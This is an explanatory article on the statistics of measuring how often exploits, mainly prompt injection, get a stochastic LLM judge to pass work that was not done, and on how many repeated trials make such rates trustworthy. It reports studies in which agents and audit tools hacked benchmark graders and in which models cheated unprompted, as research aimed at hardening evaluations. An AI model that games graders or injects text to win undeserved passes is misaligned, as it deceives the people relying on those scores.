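# How many trials a stochastic LLM judge needs before an exploit rate can be trusted, and what any-trial success shows

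## What an exploit rate measures and where the randomness comes from

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads a piece of work, most often another model's output, and returns a verdict, which may be pass or fail, a score out of ten, or a preference between two answers. Developers use judges for work that simpler graders, such as test suites and rule-based scorers, cannot check, including open-ended answers and long conversations, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) traces the method's dominance to MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule) on which GPT-4's judgments agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Many model releases now rely partly on judged scores to support their claims.

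An exploit is a submission that aims for a pass without doing the task. The usual exploit against a judge is prompt injection, in which the submission contains text that the judge treats as an instruction instead of material to grade. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt injection among eight recurring flaws in benchmark design. The paper's auditing system, BenchJack, produced working exploits for ten popular agent benchmarks, which test models that act through tools over many steps. It scored almost perfectly on nine of them without solving a single task.

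People report an exploit rate because readers can't make comparisons if they know only that a grader is exploitable. Someone reading a leaderboard wants to know how much of a 90% score could be unearned, and a developer who has just patched a grader wants to know whether the patch worked. Wang and colleagues used a rate to check repairs on four benchmarks, where rounds of attack and repair cut the share of hackable tasks from near 100% to under 10%.

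One attempt per task is enough to measure an exploit rate when the test suite gives the same result every time, but an LLM judge may pass a submission once and fail the identical submission later. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of model-based graders and notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. An item is one task or question on which someone tries an exploit. A trial is one complete attempt of a given exploit on one item, ending in one verdict. The per-trial success probability, p, is the chance that a given exploit on a given item earns a pass in one trial.

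Nobody observes p directly, only a string of passes and fails. It also belongs to the whole set-up, grading instructions included: *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026)

A survey of attacks on judges reports that the choice of prompt template alone can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

### One set of trials, three success rates

Suppose an auditor tries one exploit on five items, four times each. The results below are invented.

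| Item | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Passes | At least one pass? | All passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 of 4 | yes | yes |
| B | pass | fail | pass | pass | 3 of 4 | yes | no |
| C | fail | fail | pass | fail | 1 of 4 | yes | no |
| D | fail | pass | fail | fail | 1 of 4 | yes | no |
| E | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 4 | no | no |
| All items | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 9 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

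The mean exploit rate is the average of p over the items. The auditor estimates it at 9 out of 20, or 45%, which is the rate one official run of the benchmark would give on average. No single run gives exactly 45%; the rate is 40% in three of the columns and 60% in the other.

The any-of-k rate is the share of items on which at least one of k trials succeeds, here 80%. It is useful for a submitter who can keep trying until something works. The all-of-k rate is the share on which all k trials succeed, here 20%, and is useful for judging whether the exploit is dependable. Papers publish all three rates as a "success rate", so 80% in one paper and 20% in another may describe the same judge and exploit.

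The names for these measures vary too. Anthropic uses pass@k for any-of-k and pass^k for all-of-k. In its example, a 75% chance of success per trial gives about a 42% chance that three trials all succeed. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), who study attacks on safety-trained models, use the terms OR-aggregation and AND-aggregation. In Anthropic's guide, the two measures approach 100% and 0% by the tenth trial, which is roughly right for a task with a moderate p but need not hold across a set of items. If p on item E is truly zero, the any-of-k rate can't rise above 80% however many retries are run, and if p on item A is truly one, the all-of-k rate can't drop below 20%.

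A fourth quantity, the exploitable share, is the share of items on which p is above zero, or above a stated threshold. Auditors often want this quantity, but any-of-k is only a proxy for it. Four failures on item E do not establish that E is safe, since an exploit with a p of 0.2 would fail all four times about 41% of the time.

Published exploit rates often can't be compared directly because they measure different things. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that 22% of 1,860 terminal tasks were hackable. Three models attacked the tasks and produced 3,632 successful hacks on the 409 hackable ones, almost nine per task, so the 22% is an any-of-k rate with several attempts per task. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) instead defines "exploit rate" as the share of agent runs that trigger at least one exploit event, under instructions that never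 mention exploits. That rate measures how often a model cheats unprompted, and it could be high or low even with an ordinary grader.

### Where the randomness comes from

Token sampling is the most familiar source. A judge writes its verdict, and any reasoning before it, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns every possible token a score z, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

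P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws a token at random with those probabilities. A high temperature, T, flattens the distribution, and a low one sharpens it. At zero, the software takes the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the output at this setting as deterministic "at least theoretically".

Setting the temperature to zero can change the exploit rate itself as well as reduce the noise. Suppose a judge answers with a single token and gives "pass" a 40% probability on every item. At temperature one, the mean exploit rate is 40%, and with enough retries nearly every item will pass at least once. At temperature zero, the judge always answers "fail" and the rate is zero. If the probability of "pass" were 60%, the rate at temperature zero would be 100%. A result at one temperature is therefore a poor guide to the result at the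 other. Under sampling, a nonzero probability of "pass" is also a weak test of exploitability, because every token keeps some small probability unless the software cuts off unlikely ones. A threshold such as 5% is more informative.

Borderline cases cause most of the variation in a measured exploit rate. Monteuuis and colleagues give the example of ten responses, seven of which a judge always labels harmful and three of which it labels harmful half the time. One pass of the judge could give a rate anywhere from 70% to 100%.

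Outputs can still vary at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the sums. The lab sampled 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero from a large Qwen model and got 80 different texts. All the completions matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 had one token and 8 had another.

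So small an error can matter when two tokens are nearly tied. For *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In one case, one run put "know" ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds the same pattern in token probabilities, where numerical effects were negligible near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Verdicts should therefore be steady when an exploit makes acceptance far more probable than rejection, and vary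 between runs when the two are nearly tied.

Researchers disagree about what causes the randomness, and the answer affects how to run repeats. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the unpredictable timing of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and rejects it as incomplete, because the same operation on the same batch gives identical results every time. The lab attributes the variation to changing load from other users, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) agrees. If they are right, an auditor who repeats a judge call on a quiet private machine may see no flips and learn little about how the same judge behaves on a busy public service.

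Two further causes, routing and hardware, are harder to inspect. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through only some parts of the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that load and tiny numerical differences can change the route. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware. Ayyagari tested four judges at temperature zero and found that all had non-zero flip rates, where the flip rate is how often a verdict on an unchanged input differs between runs. Ayyagari treats batching, routing and hardware as hypotheses, since an outside user of a cloud service can measure only the effect.

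Engineers can remove the batching effect on machines they control. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that keeps the order of sums fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 of its completions were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of that software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the default. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely available serving program. Customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to make such a change. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Claude models at temperature zero, the exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Those rates compare whole texts, and two differently worded explanations can still end in the same verdict.

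Repeating a judge call on an unchanged submission shows the variation from the judge's token sampling. It shows variation from batching and routing only as far as conditions differ between calls, so forty calls in one burst may reveal less than forty spread over a week, and the effect of a hardware change may not appear at all. A cached reply shows no variation because the service returns an earlier verdict. Ayyagari did not disable caching and therefore calls the measured flip rates a lower bound.

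Repeating only the judge call measures randomness in the grading but not in the attacker's own sampling. BenchJack's end product is a fixed script, which an auditor can rerun unchanged. But in the hardening study, models attacked each task afresh, and two attempts by the same model could produce different hacks or none. For such an attacker, a full trial is a new attempt followed by a new verdict, and p averages over the different attacks it might write.

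Then there is the choice of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into prediction variance, which comes from different answers to one question, and data variance, which comes from having drawn these questions and not others:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

If we treat each item's observed share of passes in the five-item table as its true p, the variance between items is 0.135 and the average variance within items is 0.1125, for a total of 0.2475. Running more trials on the same five items shrinks the within-item part towards zero but doesn't change the between-item part. The standard error of the mean exploit rate is about 22 percentage points with one trial per item, and would still be about 16 with unlimited trials unless more items were added. If an auditor cares only about these particular items, as when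 testing every task in a published benchmark, the choice of items is not a source of error.

### Judge as target and judge as instrument

In some experiments, the exploit targets the judge itself, and the researchers count its verdicts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an attack that searches for effective text and reached success rates as high as 73.8% against a judge built on Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small Google model. If a worthless submission passes because of an unlucky draw, the pass is still real, because it would have gone into the score on a live leaderboard.

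In other experiments, the attack targets a different model, and the judge only labels whether it worked. Monteuuis and colleagues study jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that is itself a language model, reads each answer and marks it harmful or safe. An unlucky draw from the judge produces a wrong label but doesn't change whether the jailbreak worked.

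Such errors can be large. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human majority votes on 596 model answers. A dedicated classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, and 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful. If half of a set of answers were harmful, those figures imply that the classifier would report an attack success rate of about 58%, and the weakest chat model would report 3% or 4%. Errors can also be smaller. *PISmith* (2026) reports that its judge matched human labels on 196 of 200 cases.

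When the judge is the target, each new verdict is another draw from p, and an any-of-k rate describes a real danger wherever submitters get k tries. If the judge is instead the measuring instrument, calling it again on a stored answer adds no new attack, and counting any "harmful" label as a success just accumulates its false alarms. Monteuuis and colleagues require every label to agree, which filters out chance errors. But this doesn't establish their claim that an answer which passes every check is "genuinely harmful", because a judge with a consistent bias will make the same mistake every time.

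In the target setting, a submission that contains an exploit can pass for other reasons, either because the judge would have passed the poor submission anyway or because the submission actually did the task. A false success is a trial recorded as a successful exploit when the exploit did not cause an undeserved pass. The hardening study found cases of the second kind. Of 4,848 attempts that passed the graders, only 75% were marked as hacks by a judge used as a measuring instrument. Cases of the first kind can be accounted for with a control arm, a set of equally poor submissions without the exploit, which the judge grades the same number of times. *LongPIBench* (2026), a test of prompt injection in long documents, includes a comparable "no attack" condition. On an email-summary task, one model met the attacker's goal 2% of the time with no injection, compared with 36% under the simplest attack.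 That 2% is small next to 36%, but it has a larger effect under any-of-k counting: if every item had that same 2% chance, ten independent trials would produce at least one apparent success on about 18% of items.

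## The probability theory of repeated trials

The 18% in that example depends on the ten trials on an item being independent draws with the same p. Statisticians call this conditional independence because it applies once we fix the item. Most formulas for repeated trials need this assumption, but the proof that a success reveals an exploitable item does not.

### The variance of a measured exploit rate

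Suppose an auditor tries an exploit on n items, K times each, and reports the share of the nK trials that passed. On an item with success probability p, the observed share of passes averages p and has variance p(1 − p)/K, like the share of heads in K tosses of a biased coin. Because p also differs from item to item, the earlier split into data variance and prediction variance applies:

variance of one item's observed share = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K

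Var(p), the variance of p between items, is the data variance, and E[p(1 − p)], the average of p(1 − p) over items, is the prediction variance of a single trial. The reported rate is the mean of n such shares, so its variance is n times smaller:

variance of the measured rate = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this much older formula to language-model benchmarks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, trace it to generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics.

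With one trial per item, the two parts of the variance add up to μ(1 − μ)/n, where μ is the mean exploit rate. With 100 items and a mean of 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points, regardless of how p varies across the items. The distribution of p affects this standard error only when the auditor repeats trials, as the table shows. The table's last two columns are for an auditor who cares only about these 100 items.

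| p on the 100 items | New items, 1 trial | New items, 5 trials | New items, unlimited trials | These items only, 1 trial | These items only, 5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every item | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 0 on half, 1 on half | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated trials reduce the variance of the estimated exploit rate most when the judge is equally likely to pass or fail the exploit on every item. They don't reduce it at all when the judge always passes the exploit on half the items and always fails it on the rest, since a second trial just repeats the first. In Miller's example, the items' pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one trial per item, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds.

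If the 100 items are the whole population of interest, Var(p)/n drops out. Wang thinks this assumption suits few ordinary benchmarks, and gives a driving test with public questions as an exception. It suits many exploit audits better, because the auditor often wants to know how much of one particular leaderboard a cheat could win. An auditor who samples 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks to estimate the rate across all 500 multiplies Var(p)/n by four-fifths, the fraction of tasks left out, which gives the half-and-half case a standard error of about 4.5 points.

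Treating all nK trials as one independent sample misstates the error, whether the estimate is meant for new items or only for these ones. In the half-and-half case, pooling 500 trials would give an error of 2.2 points, when the right figure is 5 for new items and zero for these ones. Zhou and colleagues measured the problem with 16 models, each of which attempted 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. For a typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set. For new items, the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of single-trial variance that lies between items.

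An auditor can estimate both parts of the variance from the data. In the five-item table above, the average of p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is an item's observed share of passes, is 0.1125. This estimate of the trial variance tends to be too low because each item's spread is measured around the mean of its own four trials. Multiplying by K/(K − 1) corrects for this and gives 0.15. The observed shares have a sample variance of 0.169, which includes some trial noise. Subtracting 0.15/4 leaves 0.131 for the variance between items. This method needs at least two trials per item. Zhou and colleagues find that two or three runs are enough to estimate the parts usefully on their benchmark.

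The calculation should use the results for each item. Some researchers instead run the whole benchmark several times and use the spread of the final scores, which is much less precise. In a simulation by Wang with 100 items, five runs and p = 0.5 for every item, the variance of the estimate based on final scores was about 500 times that of the item-level estimate.

### When repetition is worth its cost

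Two published studies of how much repetition helps measured different things and got different results. Zhou and colleagues looked at single scores at a temperature of 0.3. They found that unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model, since about 80% of problems either passed on all five runs or failed on all five. Wang looked at differences between two models on the same questions, mostly at higher temperatures, and found that noise from repeated answers usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions. On one code-reasoning benchmark, the larger source of noise shifted from the choice of questions at 0.2 to the repeated answers at 0.8. Neither study used an LLM judge as the grader, so an auditor can't carry over either result.

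The distinction between a single score and a difference matters when checking a patch. Suppose there are 100 items, half with p = 0.8 and half with p = 0.2, and a patch lowers p by 0.1 on every one. If the developer measures the old and new judges on different sets of 100 items, the standard error of the measured drop is 7.0 points with one trial per item and 4.6 with ten. If both judges are measured on the same items, the differences in p between items cancel, and the standard error is 5.6 points with one trial and 1.8 with ten. The measured drop could then easily be chance with one trial per item, but with ten it is more than five standard errors from zero.

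If new items cost nothing, an auditor who wants only the mean for a wider population should spend the budget on items. Trying 500 items once each gives a standard error of 2.2 points in every row of the table, while trying 100 items five times gives anything from 2.2 to 5. But good items are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of trials per item:

K* = √( (E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p)) × (cost of an item / cost of a trial) )

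On their benchmark, repeating trials becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 model runs. The formula doesn't apply when the goal is to find which items are exploitable, because adding items gives no information about the existing ones.

As *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains, more repeats shrink random error but don't remove the effects of choices that stay the same in every trial, such as the temperature, model or scoring method.

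Lowering the temperature reduces noise within each item but can increase the variance between items. Miller shows that when p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature zero rounds each p to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between items. With 100 items, this raises the smallest standard error that repetition can reach from 2.9 to 5 points. Miller instead suggests reading the probability of the answer directly. If a judge gives its verdict as a single token and the provider returns token probabilities, one call gives p with no sampling noise. This doesn't work for a judge that reasons before it answers, since the probability of "pass" then depends on the reasoning it wrote in that call.

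### Trials needed to see a success, and what failures rule out

The chance that k independent trials all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an auditor needs that number to be 0.05 or less, which means

k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Per-trial success probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials for a 95% chance of a success | 5 | 14 | 29 | 59 | 299 |

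These figures are for one item. If all 100 items in a benchmark have p = 0.2, then 14 trials on each will miss about four items on average. To have a 95% chance of catching every one, the auditor needs 34 trials per item.

After k straight failures, solving the same equation for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/k), the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time.

| Trials, all failures | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 59 | 299 |
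|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound on p | 95% | 63% | 45% | 26% | 9.5% | 5% | 1% |

For more than about 30 trials, 3/k is a good approximation, known as the rule of three. Smaller trial counts matter more here, because auditors often stop at three or five trials. An exploit that failed in all five trials may still work 40% of the time.

Failures on many items support stronger claims about the group than about any member of it. Suppose an auditor tries 100 items five times each and sees no success in 500 trials. The 95% upper bound on p for one item chosen in advance is 45%. The bound for the average p over these 100 items is 0.6%, since a higher average would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For the average over a wider population of items, the bound is 3%, because p might be 1 on a few rare items and 0 on the rest, and repeating trials would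 then add no information beyond the first trial of each item. The auditor can also say with 95% confidence that at most two of the 100 items have a p of 0.2 or more, because three such items would fail in all fifteen of their trials at most 3.5% of the time.

A single success gives little information about the size of p. An item with p = 1% would produce at least one success in five trials about 5% of the time, so one success in five supports only a p above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Five successes in five would support a p above about 55% at the same confidence level.

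Even the 1% claim holds only for an item the auditor chose before seeing results. If 100 items all have p = 0.2%, five trials on each will produce a success on one item on average. An auditor who then claims that this item's p exceeds 1% will be wrong. The auditor can correct this by running fresh trials on the items that showed a success and calculating the bound from the fresh trials alone.

### What any-trial success proves

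An item with even one true success must have p above zero, which makes it exploitable, so the observed any-of-k rate can't exceed the exploitable share. Another trial can add an item to the successful group but never remove one, so the rate never falls as k rises. Its expected value is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over items, which approaches the exploitable share as k grows.

This proof holds even when the trials are few or not independent, but the successes must be real, so audits also need controls and human checks.

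The any-of-k rate is a lower bound on the exploitable share but not on the mean exploit rate. On the same trials it always equals or exceeds the mean, because an item with one success in four trials counts as a whole item in the any-of-4 rate and as a quarter of an item in the mean. Readers can still bound the observed mean when a paper reports only an any-of-k rate. Every successful item has at least one success in its k trials, so the mean is at least the any-of-k rate divided by k. In the five-item table, an any-of-4 rate of 80% puts the observed mean between 20% and 80%, and it was 45%. With k = 10, the same 80% would allow a mean as low as 8%.

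A more serious weakness is that a judge that samples its verdicts may give every item a p above zero, even one with no exploit, which makes the exploitable share 100% by definition. Setting a minimum p for counting an item as exploitable avoids this, but the any-of-k rate may then exceed the exploitable share. Suppose 100 items all have p = 0.02 and the auditor sets the threshold at 0.05. With ten trials per item, the expected any-of-10 rate is 18%, though no item reaches the threshold. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a more extreme example, in which an attack with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds about 60% of the time within 90 attempts. They note that a successful example shows that a vulnerability exists, but not how consistently the attack works.

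A weaker bound does survive. Write t for the threshold, and let a = 1 − (1 − t)ᵏ, the chance that an item exactly at the threshold shows a success in k trials. Items below the threshold show a success less often than that, and items above it can't do so more than always. If A is the expected any-of-k rate, then

share of items with p at or above t ≥ (A − a) / (1 − a)

For a threshold of 5% and ten trials, a, the chance that an item exactly at the threshold succeeds at least once, is about 40%. An any-of-10 rate of 80% then implies that at least 67% of items reach the threshold. A rate of 18% is below a, so it doesn't show that any items reach it. Measured rates also have sampling error, which these bounds don't include.

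Running more trials makes this bound weaker. With 100 trials, a is 99.4%, so even a 99% any-of-100 rate would not show that even one item has p above 5%. An auditor who has run 100 trials per item should report the number of successes for each item, since that count gives a direct estimate of p and the any-of-100 rate discards most of that information.

### Intervals for small numbers of trials

The usual 95% interval is the observed share of successes plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations are approximately normally distributed. After five failures in five trials, the observed share and the estimated standard error are both 0, so the interval contains only p = 0.

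*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends alternatives, including the Wilson score interval from a 1927 paper, and also tests the exact binomial interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For m trials with observed share p̂, and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[ p̂ + z²/(2m) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/(4m²) ) ] / (1 + z²/m)

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error at each candidate value of the true success rate p instead of at the observed share. The exact 95% interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the p at which the observed number of successes or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the p at which that number or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

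| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 of 5 | −15% to 55% | 3.6% to 62% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |

The exact upper limit after five failures is 52% here, not 45% as before, because this two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the earlier bound put the whole 5% at the top.

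Miller recommends the normal approximation for large evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports that with 100 questions, the approximation's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and that the Wilson interval and simple Bayesian intervals performed well. The choice of method makes little practical difference for a rate near 50% on 100 items, but it matters a lot for five trials on one item or for any rate near zero. Exploit audits often involve both few trials and rates near zero.

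The exact interval is safer for a claim that rests on one or two successes. After one success in five trials, the Wilson interval starts at 3.6%. An item with a true p of 3% produces at least one success in five trials 14% of the time, and the Wilson interval excludes the true value each time. The exact interval excludes the true value at most 5% of the time whatever p is, but is usually wider than necessary.

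All these intervals assume independent yes-or-no results with a common probability. They suit K trials on one item, or one trial on each of n randomly chosen items. They also suit an any-of-k rate for a wider population, because each item then contributes a single yes or no. If 80 of 100 items succeed at least once in k trials, the Wilson interval is 71% to 87%. The intervals don't suit a mean exploit rate from repeated trials across several items. For that, Miller computes the standard error from the items' average scores, and Zhou and colleagues use a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples the items, then the runs within each item, and recalculates the mean.

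### Estimating an any-of-k rate from more than k trials

An auditor who runs exactly k trials on an item learns only whether at least one worked. With more trials than that, a better estimate is available. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced it to measure how often a model solves a programming problem within k attempts. If c of K trials succeed, the estimate for that item is

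any-of-k = 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from K. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, so the formula asks how often a random k of the K trials would have included a success. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average, because each possible choice is itself a fair set of k independent trials. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof along these lines.

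In the five-item table, with four trials per item, the formula gives 45% for k = 1, 60% for k = 2, 70% for k = 3 and 80% for k = 4. One set of trials therefore gives the rate for every k up to four, so a reader can compare the results with those of a paper that used fewer attempts.

Estimating any-of-k by putting the observed share p̂ into 1 − (1 − p̂)ᵏ gives a result that is too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ bends downwards, so overestimates of p raise the result by less than equal underestimates reduce it. For k = 2, this method gives 56% in the same table instead of 60%. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, point out that the corresponding estimate for all-of-k, p̂ᵏ, is too high on average. The unbiased estimate of all-of-k is C(c, k)/C(K, k), which gives 30% for all-of-2 in the table, compared with 34% from p̂ᵏ.

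The error grows when someone uses few trials to predict many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict how often at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, for several jailbreak attacks. The shortcut was off by 12 percentage points on average, and in one case it predicted 67% where the measured rate was 89%.

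Chen and colleagues' formula needs at least k trials, so it can't be used when K is smaller than k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimate exists from fewer than k trials. The average value of any estimate from K trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most K, while 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ has degree k, so the two can't match for every p. To extrapolate beyond K trials, researchers must assume a shape for the distribution of p across items, usually a Beta distribution.

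Extra trials also make the estimate steadier. For an item with p = 0.1, the true chance of at least one success in five trials is 41%. Running only five trials gives an estimate of either 0 or 100%, with a standard deviation of 49 points. Running twenty trials and applying the formula reduces the standard deviation to 23 points.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against counting the test cases within a single submission as the K draws, as some users have done. The formula requires K separate draws from the model. The same mistake is easy to make with a judge that scores five criteria in one reply. Those five scores come from one call and one chain of reasoning, so they count as one trial.

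### Stopping at the first success

Attackers usually stop once something works, and many experiments do the same. Stopping early doesn't affect the any-of-k rate, since later trials couldn't change the result. Nguyen and colleagues allow early stopping in their definition of attack success rate, which caps the number of responses per request.

It does distort an estimate of p. If an auditor stops at the first success on trial T and reports 1/T, the average report is

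−p ln(p) / (1 − p)

For p = 0.1 this comes to 26%, more than two and a half times the true rate. Capping the trials at ten, and reporting zero if none succeeds, lowers it only to 24%. The estimate is too high because an early success ends the trials before failures can offset it.

Pooling the items can instead make the estimate too low. If half the items in a benchmark have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.1, the mean exploit rate is 30%. Suppose testing stops on each item at the first success or after ten trials. Averaging the items' observed success rates then gives about 46%. Dividing total successes by total trials gives about 19%, because the resistant items use up most of the trials and so get most of the weight.

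This is easy to avoid. The first trial on each item is a fair draw, so the share of items that succeed on the first trial is an unbiased estimate of the mean exploit rate. To use more of the data, an auditor can continue to the second success and report 1/(T − 1), where T is now the trial on which the second success came. This estimate is also unbiased. *Beyond Binomial and Negative Binomial* (2018) credits Haldane with analysing such rules, which fix the number of successes in advance and let the number of trials vary. Running the same number of trials on every item is simpler and also avoids the problem.

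An auditor who gives up when the first five trials fail will abandon an item with p = 0.1 about 59% of the time. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) discusses this risk for automated rules that end an evaluation once the estimate looks precise, because a string of failures quickly makes a rate near zero look precise. Its remedy is to require stronger evidence before stopping when observed success is low.

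### Correlated and cached trials

Caching is the simplest way for independence to fail. If nine of ten verdicts are copies of the first, the ten trials give no more information than one. Ten failures then give an upper bound on p of 95%, rather than the 26% in the table for independent trials. Ten successes are equally misleading, because an all-of-10 rate computed from them is a one-trial rate.

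Repeated verdicts can also agree because the judge is consistent. When Monteuuis and colleagues set their judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave the same success rate as requiring one. From agreement alone, an auditor can't distinguish a judge whose p is near 0 or 1 from one whose calls were copies. If the judge samples its reasoning, the auditor can also compare the wording, since ten identical explanations at a high temperature would suggest a cache.

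Partly correlated trials add information, but less than independent ones. If r is the correlation between any two trials on the same item, K trials estimate the item's p about as well as K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent trials. With r = 0.5, ten trials are about as informative as 1.8 independent ones.

Suppose an exploit works 40% of the time when the judge's servers are busy and never when they are quiet, and they are busy on half of all days. Its average p is 0.2. Ten trials on ten randomly chosen days have an 89% chance of at least one success, but ten trials in a single afternoon have only a 50% chance. Such positive correlation lowers any-of-k rates and raises all-of-k rates, compared with independent trials at the same average p. The lower bound on the exploitable share still holds, because a success still shows that the exploit can work, but failures become less informative.

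Auditors may be unable to check for caching or drift in the service after the fact. Zhou and colleagues say that either would violate their model, and that they couldn't test for drift because they sent their requests in batches and didn't know the processing order. Recording the time of every call, spreading calls over days and turning off caching where the provider allows it all take little effort at the start of an audit.

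Items may also depend on one another. Miller cites reading tests that ask several questions about one passage, and finds that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one benchmark. If 100 items come from 20 templates, and an exploit works on either every item from a template or none, the auditor has only 20 independent observations. At a mean of 0.5, the standard error is then 11 percentage points instead of 5.

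The attack can also make results correlated across items. Suppose a model writes one new exploit at the start of each run and the auditor applies it to all 100 items. If half of such exploits work on every item and half work on none, each run's measured exploit rate will be either 0% or 100%. Adding items won't reduce that spread, and the only remedy is more runs, each with a newly written exploit.

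## Experiments that grade the same answer many times

The number of trials an audit needs depends on how p varies across items, which has to be measured. Several researchers have measured it on ordinary answers that contain no exploit. They send each stored answer to the same judge many times and count how often the verdict changes. Any change must come from the judge or the service that runs it.

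### Four judges at temperature zero

Ayyagari had ten models answer the prompts of three benchmarks once. Four judges, all run through Google's cloud platform, then graded each of these answers ten times at temperature zero. On two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer and returns a win, a loss or a tie. On the third, MT-Bench, the judge gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

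For the two comparison benchmarks, an item's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. With R runs there are R(R − 1)/2 pairs, so

flip rate of an item = (pairs of runs with different verdicts) / (R(R − 1)/2)

An answer with seven wins and three losses in ten runs has 21 disagreeing pairs out of 45, a flip rate of 47%. A change from a win to a tie counts as much as a change from a win to a loss. The flip rate for a whole benchmark is the average over its items, and it is the product of two other quantities:

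waver fraction = share of items with a flip rate above zero

conditional intensity = average flip rate among those items

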